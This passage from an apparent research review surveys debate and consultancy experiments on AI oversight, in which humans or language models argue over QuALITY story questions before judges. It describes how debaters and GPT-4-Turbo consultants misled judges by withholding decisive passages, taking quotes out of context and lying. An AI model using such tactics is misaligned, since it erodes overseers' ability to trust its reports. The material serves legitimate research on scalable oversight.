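Under the simple scheme, judges who read the opening arguments were right two percentage points less often and wrong about three points more often than judges who saw only the excerpts. Neither difference is statistically significant. With 16 judges, the experiment could easily have missed a small harm or benefit, but the table shows no sign of the large benefit that debate is supposed to bring.

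The counter-arguments barely changed the rate of wrong verdicts, which went from 20.4% to 20.7% under the simple scheme and stayed at 13.3% under the other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), rebuttals similarly made little difference to language model judges, which were as accurate after one turn as after two.

Persuasion explains few of the wrong verdicts in these experiments. Judges who read no arguments chose the wrong answer about 17% of the time, because the questions were hard and the wrong answers plausible. The arguments raised that rate by at most three or four percentage points. This is a net increase, though, so the arguments could have misled more judges than it suggests if they also led nearly as many others to the right answer.

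### Confident errors and the reward for abstaining

Under the simple payment scheme, judges who read arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right than judges who did not. When the payments encouraged abstention, judges who read arguments gave slightly fewer confident verdicts, both right and wrong. Parrish and colleagues conclude that arguments may do more harm when little is at stake. The evidence for this is weak, because only the payment scheme had a statistically significant effect on confidence.

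Encouraging judges to abstain reduced both wrong and correct verdicts. Among judges who had read both the arguments and the counter-arguments, wrong verdicts fell from 20.7% to 13.3% and correct ones from 72.2% to 64.7%, a loss of about one correct verdict for each error avoided. Judges who saw only excerpts lost about two. If the judges had abstained at random, they would have lost roughly four, so they had some sense of when they were likely to be wrong.

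The better exchange rate among judges who read arguments might mean that seeing a case for each side helps people notice when they are unsure, or it might be chance. The researchers did not set out to test this, and they changed the instructions along with the payments, after the judges had already practiced.

When a debate fails to reveal the correct answer, it is safer for the judge to abstain than to choose a wrong one. Bowman writes that the group had accepted that debate will sometimes fail, and wanted to know whether it "tends to fail gracefully", with every outcome either correct or a draw. In the second experiment, judges had a strong incentive to abstain but still chose the wrong answer in more than one case in eight.

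### How the writers defended false answers

Parrish and colleagues print one exchange from the second experiment, on a question they picked at random about *The Snare* (Smith, 1956). In the story, an automated alien ship carries four people away from the Moon. The question is about the ship's main concern. The correct answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its master. The wrong answer is to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them, though there are no bounty hunters in the story.

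The writer defending the wrong answer quotes the machine's remark that its masters will be displeased if a passenger arrives damaged. The writer then quotes a passenger named Kane, who repeats the remark and asks what it indicates, and claims that Kane is hinting at bounty hunters, who typically want their captives unharmed. The second quote ends before Kane answers the question. In the story, he answers that the machine must have a conscience, so he can put pressure on it by threatening to kill the passengers.

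In the counter-argument, the writer for the wrong side accuses the correct side of deceptively hiding the masters' ill intent, and offers two more excerpts. The first, "The end of the line", sounds like a threat, but Kane grunts it when he reaches a blank wall at the end of a corridor. In the second, Kane compares the passengers to rabbits in a snare. The ship is a trap, but the machine explains that its masters feel "only compassion and curiosity".

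The writer for the correct side points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes the machine saying that its masters want only to question and examine the passengers. The first point should decide the debate, but no excerpt can prove that something is missing from a story. The judge has to search the text or trust the writer, whom the opposing writer has just called deceptive.

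To find out how common such tactics were, four of the researchers read four stories and all the arguments about them, and studied 20 of the questions in detail. On factual questions, where one answer is plainly false, the writers defending the true answer mostly pointed to the passages that proved it. Those defending the false answer used a wider range of tactics, including taking facts out of context and lying. Parrish and colleagues thought the wrong side was at a strong disadvantage on these questions.

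The wrong side had a better chance on interpretive questions, such as those about a story's mood. The two arguments often looked about equally convincing, and several researchers thought that some of these questions were debatable, with one answer only better or more complete than the other.

Barnes had met a related difficulty in her own debates about a short story. In a comment on Bowman's post, she explained that people often cannot trace their sense of what a text implies to particular phrases, because it may come from the style or the choice of words. A debater may therefore be right but have nothing to show the judge. Barnes also described cases where the evidence is many quotations that each prove little. The correct debater then has to convince the judge that each quotation adds to the evidence rather than repeating the others.

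Some judges relied on rules of thumb that a writer arguing for the wrong answer could exploit. In the survey after the pilot, most of the 28 judges who replied said they looked for logical inconsistencies or asked which argument made the most sense. Many used the excerpts, more to rule out an answer than to confirm one. Several said they chose the option with the more detailed answers, though a writer can add detail to a false case as easily as to a true one. This preference fits the advantage that longer arguments had in the first experiment.

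### Which explanation fits

The second experiment counts against the idea that the arguments failed only because the writers had worked independently. The researchers found that 90% of the correct side's counter-arguments and 85% of the wrong side's clearly responded to the opposing case. The writing was also rated fairly well, with averages on a ten-point scale ranging from 7.1 for the wrong side's counter-arguments to 7.9 for the correct side's.

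Still, the back-and-forth was very limited. Different people wrote the arguments and the counter-arguments, nobody replied to a counter-argument, and the judge could not question either side. In the exchange about *The Snare*, the judge might have ended the dispute by asking where the story mentions bounty hunters.

Time pressure does not explain much either. In a pilot for the first experiment, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. The longer limits made little difference, and they helped most when judges had only the story. Judges in the second experiment had five minutes for each verdict and still gained nothing from the arguments. A judge with 20 minutes could have read the story, which would have removed the knowledge gap the experiment was designed to test.

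Arguable questions probably caused some of the errors, but they cannot explain all of them, because careful readers with unlimited time do much better on hard QuALITY questions than these judges did. How much the arguable questions mattered is also unclear, because the researchers sorted only a small sample by type and did not report accuracy for each type.

Bowman called the first result "a very slight update" towards the view that debate is hard to use in practice. After the second result, he wrote that the group remained broadly optimistic about debate, but not for this task with such tight limits on time and discussion. Debate later worked better at the same university, when Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges, selected questions more strictly and let the judge decide when to end the debate.

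## Live debates between skilled human debaters at New York University

In 2023, Michael and colleagues used the QuALITY stories again, this time mostly with competitive debaters. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. Participants served as both debaters and judges.

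### How the debates worked

The debaters read the whole story, which averaged about 27,700 characters, and the judge saw only what they quoted from it. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including at most 250 characters of quotation. The researchers used only hard questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. They also dropped questions that could be answered from one or two sentences of the story.

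Each debate began with the judge stating how likely each answer seemed. In 91% of debates, the judge gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so few judges had an opinion to start with. The debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time, then took turns. After every round, the judge revised the probabilities, questioned the debaters or requested a particular quotation, and decided whether to continue. The judge saw the speeches only after both were finished, because debaters defending the wrong answer tended to take longer and the delay would have revealed which side they were on.

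The 2018 proposal had judges vote against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule, because an honest debater can misread a story. They asked judges simply to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct, and they scored each judge as follows:

score = log<sub>2</sub>(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gives to the true answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Suppose a judge continues twice, then gives one answer a 90% probability and stops. If that answer is true, the score is log<sub>2</sub>(0.9) − 0.10, or about −0.25. If the answer is false, p is 0.1 and the score is about −3.42. The best possible score is zero, and a judge who says 50% and stops immediately gets −1.

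The penalty of 0.05 is small enough that a judge who is 90% sure gains from another round even if it raises their confidence by only two percentage points. Judges competed on a leaderboard for the best average score, but their hourly pay did not depend on their score.

For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, giving the consultant twice as much space per round as a debater got. A consultant defending the false answer could not refuse to talk, because the judge knew which answer the consultant was defending and would have taken silence as an admission that it was false.

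### Results in the four conditions

The researchers also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters. The judges were human throughout.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
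| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.04). The AI results fall between the two and do not differ significantly from either.

Human debate was also the only condition in which judges averaged better than −1, the score for answering 50% and stopping immediately. Judges in the other conditions averaged worse than −1 even though they were right at least 74% of the time, partly because they were penalized for continuing and partly because confident mistakes lose many points. A judge who is 99% sure of the wrong answer gets about −6.6 before any penalty for continuing. Judges were overconfident in human debates too, and were wrong 12% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

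Consultants, who argued without an opponent, deceived the judge 40% of the time when they defended the false answer. They defended each answer about equally often, so the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges believed honest consultants about 88% of the time. In debates, where each side faced an opponent, the wrong side won 16% of the time and the correct side won 84%, only slightly less often than honest consultants did.

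GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the false answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the true one. The judges had learned its habits and shared tips in feedback sessions, such as asking for a summary of the whole story, which often revealed the true answer. Michael and colleagues suspect that training GPT-4 to be helpful and honest had made it worse at deceiving. GPT-4 also argued weakly in debates, where it quoted about a third as much per round as the humans did, and 35% of what it quoted was repetition, compared with 3% for the humans.

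Accuracy was higher with student debaters than with GPT-4 in debate (84% versus 78%), but lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%). The researchers interpret this as a trend in which debate gets better and consultancy gets worse as debaters become more skilled. The trend fits the theory, but neither difference is statistically significant on its own, and debating students differ from GPT-4 in more than argumentative skill.

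### The same story with and without an opponent

Michael and colleagues publish transcripts that they picked to illustrate particular points. Four of them concern the question of why Pashkov, a Russian spy in *The Cool War*, sells ammunition to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to make trouble for the Americans. The wrong answer is easy to support with a quotation, because Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." But he also pockets an invoice from their table and leaves it in a stolen car, which implicates them.

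In the human debate, the judge was 70% in favour of the wrong answer after the opening arguments. The debater defending the correct answer then quoted the passage about the planted invoice and pointed out that it comes after the sale. The judge ended the debate after three rounds, 99% sure of the correct answer.

The human consultant had to defend the wrong answer and kept it plausible for 11 rounds. At one point the judge asked what a dishonest debater would cite for the other answer. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans are arrested, left out that Pashkov had planted the invoice, and added that the case for that answer would be hard to argue convincingly. The judge ended 60% confident in the wrong answer, remarking that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

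A persistent judge can sometimes uncover evidence that a consultant leaves out. In the story *Muck Man*, convicts have their bodies altered for work on other planets and become "changelings". A consultant argued that the main benefit of this was superhuman powers. The judge noticed gaps between the quotations and asked for the missing lines. The consultant supplied the words on either side of one gap but skipped the middle. When the judge asked again, the consultant provided it: "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". After nine rounds the judge was 90% sure of the correct answer, which was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. Michael and colleagues say this outcome was not typical.

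### Why judges chose the wrong answer

For every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict, the researchers recorded all the causes they could find. They published percentages, which match totals of 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies. The table gives the corresponding counts and omits three causes that each applied to only one or two debates.

| Cause | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
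|---|---|---|
| Correct side failed to use important evidence | 11 (46%) | 5 (20%) |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the correct side | 9 (38%) | 5 (20%) |
| Wrong side played to the judge's false intuition | 7 (29%) | 6 (24%) |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 (25%) | 2 (8%) |
| Debaters did not respond to each other | 5 (21%) | 0 |
| Judge misread the question | 4 (17%) | 1 (4%) |
| Question or marked answer was faulty | 3 (13%) | 1 (4%) |
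| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 3 (13%) | 2 (8%) |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| Correct side said something false and was exposed | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a lying consultant | – | 13 (52%) |

These shares come from only 24 debates, so a single debate moves a share by about four percentage points, and six cases out of 24 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 45%. The researchers tagged only the debates that went wrong, so it is unknown how often judges missed an argument, or debaters overlooked a good quotation, in the 130 debates that ended correctly.

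That gap matters most when a judge stops too early. After one round, neither debater has rebutted anything, because they write their opening statements without seeing each other's. One debate about *The Avenger* ended at this point. The question was what the opening scene reveals about Robert, who has killed a man named Peter. The correct debater said that Robert felt emotional about the killing and quoted the scene, in which a tear runs down his cheek. The opponent said that Robert had completely embraced cold logic, and quoted a much later speech in which he calls himself a being of logic. The judge complained that the correct debater relied on early information and ended the debate with 70% confidence in the wrong answer, so the correct debater had no chance to point out that the question was about the opening scene.

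But judges who stop after one round can also be right. In a debate about *The Five Hells of Orion*, one of five human debates that the researchers chose at random to print, the judge stopped after the openings, 99% sure of the correct answer. The table doesn't count such cases, so it can't show how much an extra round would improve accuracy. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round after the openings and after any change of mind, which would have prolonged eight of the 24 failed debates. They had set the penalty low to keep judges going, and think the effort of judging another round may have been a deterrent they had not allowed for.

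In the two debates where the correct debater said something false, exposing the falsehood helped the wrong side win. One was about *Stalemate in Space*, in which Evelyn, a spy, deceives an enemy commander named Perat. The correct answer was that Perat trusted her because she had fooled him, and the correct debater opened by quoting that he "accepted her at her own face value", which nearly proves it. The wrong-side debater then brought up a scene in which Evelyn shoots her father. The correct debater lied, claiming that another woman had fired the gun, though who fired it had little to do with whether Perat had been fooled. The opponent quoted passages that placed only Evelyn and Perat on the balcony, and the judge ended 99% sure of the wrong answer.

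In another debate, about *Jupiter's Joke*, the debater arguing for the correct answer made an honest mistake, saying that some emeralds were on Jupiter when they were on Mars. The debater later admitted to having read too quickly. The opponent, arguing for the wrong answer, conceded that there was no direct evidence for the ransom plot that answer depended on. The judge still chose the wrong answer with 90% confidence, and said the "flat-out lie" about the emeralds was reason enough.

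The participants developed the norm of punishing lies this heavily over months of debating, without the judges being told to do so. The norm is usually sensible, since a debater caught lying is more likely to be arguing for the wrong answer. But it also gives a debater on the wrong side a reason to search for any slip by the opponent, however irrelevant. Michael and colleagues expect the norm to work better with stronger debaters, who would make fewer slips.

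Rhetoric alone accounts for only two of the 24 errors. This may be because most of the judges were trained debaters who knew the rhetorical tricks, and because its influence is hard to spot in a transcript. Appeals to a false intuition were more common. The judges had no prior beliefs about the story, so the intuition was only a sense of what sounded plausible.

Michael and colleagues conclude from the table that more careful judges would miss fewer arguments and end debates later, and that more skilled debaters would find the evidence that the correct side left unused. In consultancy, the main failure is that a liar withholds the decisive passage, and they expect this to get worse as the liar becomes more skilled. They concede that skill would also help the wrong side in debate, so the net effect needs testing.

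### What changed since the 2022 experiments

Researchers at the same university had twice failed to show that debate helps with questions from this dataset. The new debates ran longer than two turns, but much else changed too, so the extra length may not explain the better result.

| | 2022, one turn | 2022, two turns | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for five minutes per verdict | Only what the debaters quoted |
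| Comparison condition | Story alone, or story with excerpts | Story with excerpts | One adviser, who defends a false answer half the time |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers, with new ones for the counter-arguments | Mostly competitive debaters |
| Judges | 194 crowd workers | 16 freelancers, the best of 32 | The same people as the debaters |
| Feedback to judges | Right answer after each question | Bonus earned after each question | Right answer after each debate, plus group reviews of failures |
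| Judge can question debaters | No | No | Yes |
| Length | One turn | Two turns | Judge decides (average 2.7 rounds) |

The comparison condition matters most, because it determines what each experiment measures. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped judges who already had well-chosen excerpts, and found that they did not. In the 2023 study, Michael and colleagues found that adding an opponent helped judges who were otherwise relying on a single adviser who might be lying. These findings can both be true, since the 2023 study had no group of judges who saw only the debaters' quotations and so cannot show whether the arguments added anything to them.

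Consultancy, which uses a single adviser, also doesn't require assigning the adviser's answer at random. The post *Open consultancy* proposes training an untrusted AI to give the most convincing answers and justifications it can, then letting it choose which answer to defend. The 2023 study did not test this kind of adviser.

In 2022, judges who distrusted both writers could ignore their arguments and search the story, and some did. In 2023, judges could not see the story, so they had to rely on the arguments. Because of this difference, and because the questions also differ, Michael and colleagues warn against directly comparing the two projects' accuracy figures.

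The participants were also more skilled, which could have helped either side. Trained debaters argue better for false answers as well as true ones, while judges who have defended false answers know where to look for weaknesses. Feedback changed less than the other conditions, since the 2022 judges also learned how they had done after each question. The difference was that participants now discussed failures as a group, including the debaters from both sides.

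Debates in 2023 were only slightly longer, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with the two turns of the second 2022 experiment. The consultancies lasted four rounds and gave worse results, so the number of rounds cannot explain debate's lead over consultancy. Michael and colleagues give more weight to the debates being open-ended. In 2022, debaters writing counter-arguments knew that nobody would answer them, whereas in 2023 an opponent could always answer a lie in the next round. This is plausible, and the judge's reversal over *The Cool War* is an example of a later round helping. But the researchers did not run fixed-length debates for comparison, so they could not separate this effect from the others.

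A later experiment by two members of the group and a colleague separated some of them, but it used language models as both debaters and judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant. Accuracy rose to 72% when the judge assessed a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers averaged the two assessments, and to 75% when the judge read both consultants side by side, though neither had seen the other's case. Full debate, in which each side could respond to the other, reached 77%. Hearing both sides without rebuttal therefore accounted for seven of the nine points gained. Human judges may use rebuttals better than that model did, but the result is a reason not to credit the 2023 improvement to rebuttal until someone tests its effect on people separately from that of hearing both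 sides.

### How firm the result is

Critics have said that ten points is a small effect for the study's sample size. With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, the data are compatible with a true advantage of about zero to 21 points. The researchers also compared several pairs of conditions without correcting for the number of comparisons, which makes a p-value of 0.04 weaker evidence. They reply that human debate against human consultancy was the comparison they had set out to make, and that they had expected a difference. More data would have been hard to collect, since each debate took about two hours of people's time in total.

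They also argue that the experiment was a hard test for debate. The debaters' only advantage was having read a short story, and a persistent consultancy judge can remove much of that advantage by asking questions. If so, an opponent should help more when the experts know far more than the judge, though the study doesn't test this.

The researchers also reply that careful judging could raise accuracy to 90% or more. They point to two judges, both members of the research team, who had the best records and made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged. But the other judges were right only about 80% of the time. The two best judges had also helped design the experiment, so other careful people might not match their record.

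The timing of the experiment could also have affected the result. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023, introduced consultancy in June and added the AI debaters in July. People joined and left along the way, so the conditions had different mixes of judges. To check whether this explained the result, Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that lets skill vary between judges, both overall and within each condition. In that model, a typical judge is right about 86% of the time with human debate and 75% with human consultancy, and the difference remains barely significant (p = 0.0487).

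The model doesn't correct for participants' practice. By June, many had spent months on debates and were new to consultancy, which would favour debate. But those months had also taught them how people lie about these stories, which would help them question a consultant. Only running debate and consultancy at the same time would show which effect was larger.

The researchers also held several debates on some of the questions, which could distort the result if a few questions reliably favoured the wrong side. In that case, verdicts on the same question would agree with each other more than verdicts in general. They did not, as the variance of the verdicts was 0.15 within a question and 0.13 across all human debates. This is weak evidence that the 16% of wrong verdicts did not come from a small set of questions on which the false answer nearly always wins, because there were on average fewer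 than 1.5 debates per question.

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) lists the use of a single type of task as a caveat and cites the weaker results of Kenton and colleagues on questions without a hidden text.

The 16% figure also depends on how hard the wrong-side debaters tried. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily. In one of the five randomly chosen debates, about the population of an alien people called the Uxen, the wrong-side debater used their entire second speech to ask to win because it would make them happy. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts would have no reason to give up and would have far more chances to find out what works.

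## Debates between language models selected for persuasiveness

Between November 2023 and January 2024, Khan and colleagues ran debates about QuALITY stories with language models in place of the human debaters, to see how verdicts change as debaters get better at winning. Each model wrote several candidate arguments, and a second model picked the one most likely to convince the judge. The researchers did not train the models to win.

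### The debates that people judged

In the main test with human judges, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo read a story and argued for opposing answers. They debated for three rounds, writing at the same time. Each argument could have at most 150 words, so a full transcript had at most 900. A consultant could write 300 words per round, so judges read about as much in consultancy as in debate. Software compared every quotation with the story, and the judge's screen showed exact matches in green and all other quotations in yellow.

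Khan and colleagues hired 30 judges, who practised for a week on easy questions with the right answers shown, then spent a week on hard questions without feedback. The researchers kept 21 of them, dropping those who often disagreed with the others or explained their verdicts badly. They ignored accuracy when choosing, because someone supervising a real system would not know the right answers. The 21 judges then gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, again without feedback.

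Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People with no help were right 60% of the time, but they answered a separate set of 24 questions, so debate's lead over them is approximate.

In some debates the judge read a finished transcript, and in others the judge could comment or ask questions after each round. Judges were equally accurate in both formats, which surprised the researchers. This result casts some doubt on the idea that the judge's questions explain the good results in the live debates between human debaters at New York University.

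These judges were slightly underconfident in debates, unlike the judges in New York, who had been overconfident. They had played a calibration training game beforehand and could not report more than 95% confidence. When they read finished debates and were at least 75% confident, they were right 94% of the time.

Several judges answered each question, each after reading a newly generated debate. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six verdicts per question, accuracy rose to between 95% and 98%, depending on how they combined the verdicts. Pooling cannot correct a question on which the false answer wins most debates. Most wrong verdicts therefore came from one judge's lapse or a weak performance in one debate, and few questions reliably favoured the wrong side.

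### Measuring persuasiveness

The simplest measure of a debater's persuasiveness is its win rate, the share of verdicts in its favor. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters argue every question twice, swapping answers, and averaged the results. A win rate can be calculated without knowing which answer is true, so the measure would also work on questions that no human can answer.

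To compare many debaters, the researchers converted win rates into Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. If two debaters have ratings E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub>, the first should win this share of debates against the second:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>2</sub> − E<sub>1</sub>)/400</sup>)

The researchers ran a tournament among 20 debaters, all versions of four models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They chose the debaters' ratings to best fit the observed win rates. A debater is expected to win 50% of the time against an opponent with an equal rating, 64% with a lead of 100 points, and 76% with a lead of 200.

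They also gave each debater one rating for defending true answers and another for false ones. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the formula predicts judge accuracy from the difference between these two ratings. If a debater has a rating of 100 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the predicted accuracy is 64%. If it becomes more persuasive and both ratings rise by 100, the prediction is still 64%. Accuracy improves only if persuasiveness helps the true side more than the false side.

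### Selecting the most convincing argument

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive mainly with best-of-N, which works as follows:

1. The debater writes N versions of its next argument. The researchers tried values of N up to 32 and used 16 in the main test with people.
2. The software checks the quotations in each version.
3. A preference model, usually GPT-4-Turbo, reads the debate so far with one version added. It cannot see the story. In place of the opponent's argument, it sees a stock sentence saying that the opponent's answer is the best.
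4. The preference model gives the probability that it would choose the debater's answer. The version with the highest probability goes into the debate.

In one example, a debater had to argue that a story's narrator does not see a con man as a hero. A preference model scored one version of the argument 99.98% and another 95.4%, so the first would go into the debate. The model isn't given the correct answer, so it selects whichever version looks more convincing from the judge's position.

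Best-of-16 selection approximates training a debater by reinforcement learning but takes less compute. Researchers have since done such training with AI judges. Best-of-16 can find a trick that the model already uses in one argument out of 16, but it will usually miss one that appears once in 10,000. Training can make a rare trick common by rewarding it whenever it wins. The post *Debate with self play best of n optimization* therefore treats good results from this kind of selection as necessary but not sufficient evidence that training would work.

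### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

More persuasive debaters led AI judges to more accurate verdicts. Every debater was more persuasive when defending the true answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, the judge was more accurate when the debaters were higher-rated. The trend held with three models as the judge.

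Consultancy showed the opposite trend. As consultants became more persuasive, they improved more at defending false answers than true ones, and accuracy fell.

Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training with RLHF explains the result for consultancy. It had already made them good at defending correct answers, so selection had more room to improve their defence of false ones. In debate, quotations may be part of the explanation. Higher-rated debaters used longer genuine quotations and more of them, and a story usually contains better evidence for the true answer than for the false one.

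In another test, AI judges were most accurate when they saw only the debaters' quotations, less accurate when they also saw the arguments, and least accurate when they saw only the arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore helped the wrong side. Parrish and colleagues had found something similar with people in 2022, when adding written arguments to well-chosen excerpts brought no benefit. Selecting debaters for persuasiveness may therefore have improved verdicts mostly because those debaters chose better evidence. If so, the result may not carry over to questions where nobody can check a quotation. Khan and colleagues concede that without verified evidence, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is correct.

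### What the researchers tested on people

Most of the evidence about persuasiveness comes from AI judges.

| Finding | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate beats consultancy | Yes, 88% against 78% | Yes, 76% against 54% |
| Questions from the judge improve debate | No difference | No, accuracy fell |
| Judges are overconfident in debates | No, slightly underconfident | Yes |
| Debates between weaker models give less accurate verdicts | Yes, with two weaker models | Yes |
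| Selecting more persuasive arguments improves debate | No controlled test | Yes |
| More persuasive consultants reduce accuracy | Wrong consultants from two weaker models fooled people less | Yes |

In the only human experiment that varied the debaters' ratings, judges gave 519 verdicts on debates and consultancies by two models weaker than GPT-4-Turbo, which was rated 141. The two were versions of Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5 (rated −60). People judged less accurately with either of them than with GPT-4-Turbo, which agrees with the results from AI judges. But GPT-4-Turbo is also better at understanding a story and finding evidence in it, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of persuasiveness. The experiment also used different questions from the main test.

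The two weaker models produced very similar results with human judges, although their ratings, which came entirely from AI judges, were 139 points apart. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models differ in what persuades them. The ratings are therefore only a rough guide to how well a debater persuades people.

The researchers also ran smaller human experiments while refining their methods. When judges read debates as finished transcripts, their accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across these experiments and the main test. That range includes the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4 without selecting arguments for persuasiveness. The question sets differed, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, but selecting persuasive arguments produced no clear gain in human judges' accuracy.

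Experiments that selected arguments for persuasiveness show no clear harm to human judges' accuracy, but a language model chose the arguments in all of them, so the selection did not look for arguments that mislead people. When Khan and colleagues used one model to select arguments and a different one to judge them, persuasiveness and accuracy were less closely related. Selecting arguments by human verdicts might reveal weaknesses that people have and GPT-4-Turbo doesn't.

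### Why people chose the wrong answer

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts for all 161 wrong verdicts in the main test and recorded every cause of error they found. The percentages they report are consistent with 57 wrong verdicts in debates and 104 in consultancies.

| Cause | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct side chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
| Correct side did not answer the opponent adequately | 26% | – |
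| Quotations could not easily show the correct answer | 26% | 5% |
| Judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| Story only implied the correct answer | 14% | 4% |
| Exchange was confusing even for an attentive judge | 9% | 1% |
| Judge relied on a wrong intuition | 5% | 3% |
| Correct side ignored the judge's question | 5% | 3% |
| Judge selected the wrong answer by accident | 4% | 3% |
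| Judge made an invalid leap of logic | 2% | 4% |
| Correct side used unverified quotations | 0% | 3% |
| Judge trusted a wrong consultant without plausible evidence | – | 14% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a wrong consultant | – | 74% |

In most of the debates where judges chose the wrong answer, the debaters defending the correct answer argued badly. They often failed to quote a passage from the story that proved their answer or disproved one of their opponent's claims. They also repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead of adding evidence. Unused evidence had also been the most common cause of wrong verdicts in the New York debates.

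Better models should make fewer of these mistakes. They would help less where the true answer is only implied or is hard to prove with quotations, because that difficulty comes from the story. A better model would also find more misleading quotations when defending the false answer.

The table gives little information about how the wrong side won. Apart from consultants withholding evidence, its categories describe faults of the judge, the correct side or the question, and none covers misleading arguments by the debater on the wrong side. The researchers' count does not distinguish a judge who carelessly missed key evidence from one whose attention that debater drew away from it.

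### Whether the wrong side could lie

If the debater assigned the false answer concedes, the judge reaches the correct verdict without being tested. This was a problem because AI companies had trained these models to be honest. Khan and colleagues found that models defending a false answer often conceded, even when explicitly told not to. Advising these debaters on how to deceive raised judges' accuracy, usually because the model admitted that it was defending the wrong answer.

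The researchers therefore gave both sides the same instructions and had each model confirm its assigned answer before it started. They also recommend stories over exam questions for such experiments. A long story nearly always contains something that seems to support the false answer, but a model defending a false answer in mathematics may find nothing plausible to say and concede.

The consultancy results show that GPT-4-Turbo could deceive people about stories. In 74% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would disprove it, and the judge's questions failed to bring out the missing passages. An opponent in a debate is well placed to expose this kind of lying by omission. The researchers acknowledge they don't know whether debate would work with models more inclined to deceive.

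Researchers at New York University tried to test a wider gap between debaters and judges, but abandoned the project after two pilots because the models were too bad at lying. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, they recruited five people with no programming experience who had already judged debates for Khan and colleagues. For each question, judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the program would produce. They could question the models and search the web. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies.

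The first pilot used fairly easy programs and GPT-4-Turbo, which could not argue competently for the false outputs. The second used harder programs and Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if its instructions hinted at lying. The researchers removed the hints and gave the side arguing for the false output a doctored record of the program's steps to argue from. The models still made obvious mistakes, and on the harder programs the side arguing for the correct output also made too many mistakes.

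The group had included consultancy partly to check that the experiment was valid, because if a lone adviser can't fool the judge, an opponent has little deception to prevent. Judges did so well with consultancy that the group concluded the setup could not test debate, and did not count the pilots as evidence against debate. The same check is useful for other experiments. High accuracy in a debate is more impressive if the same models can deceive the same judges when they argue alone, as GPT-4-Turbo could about stories.

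Elasky and Nakasako later compared debate with consultancy on programming and reasoning problems, using AI judges weaker than the debaters. Debate did not meaningfully improve accuracy with either of their two pairs of models. On the programming problems, though, both GPT-5-mini debaters proposed a correct solution in 82% of rounds, so neither debater was defending a wrong answer in most of those debates.

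### Arguing for what the model believes

A model might also argue less well for an answer it considers false, even if it never concedes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. To find out what a model believed, they asked it each question five times and took its most frequent answer. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, leaving 145. Four models debated these questions, and a fifth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

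All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. If the same is true of factual questions, debaters assigned the wrong answer in other experiments may have been at a disadvantage, because they could read the story and would often have known that their answer was false. Part of the correct side's advantage would then come from the models' own beliefs, and a model trained to win on either side might lose that disadvantage.

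But the judge's opinions could also explain the result. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge picked the same position on a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were debating or which side each took. If the debaters tended to share the judge's opinions, as models with similar training may well do, then a debater arguing for its own belief was usually also arguing for the judge's.

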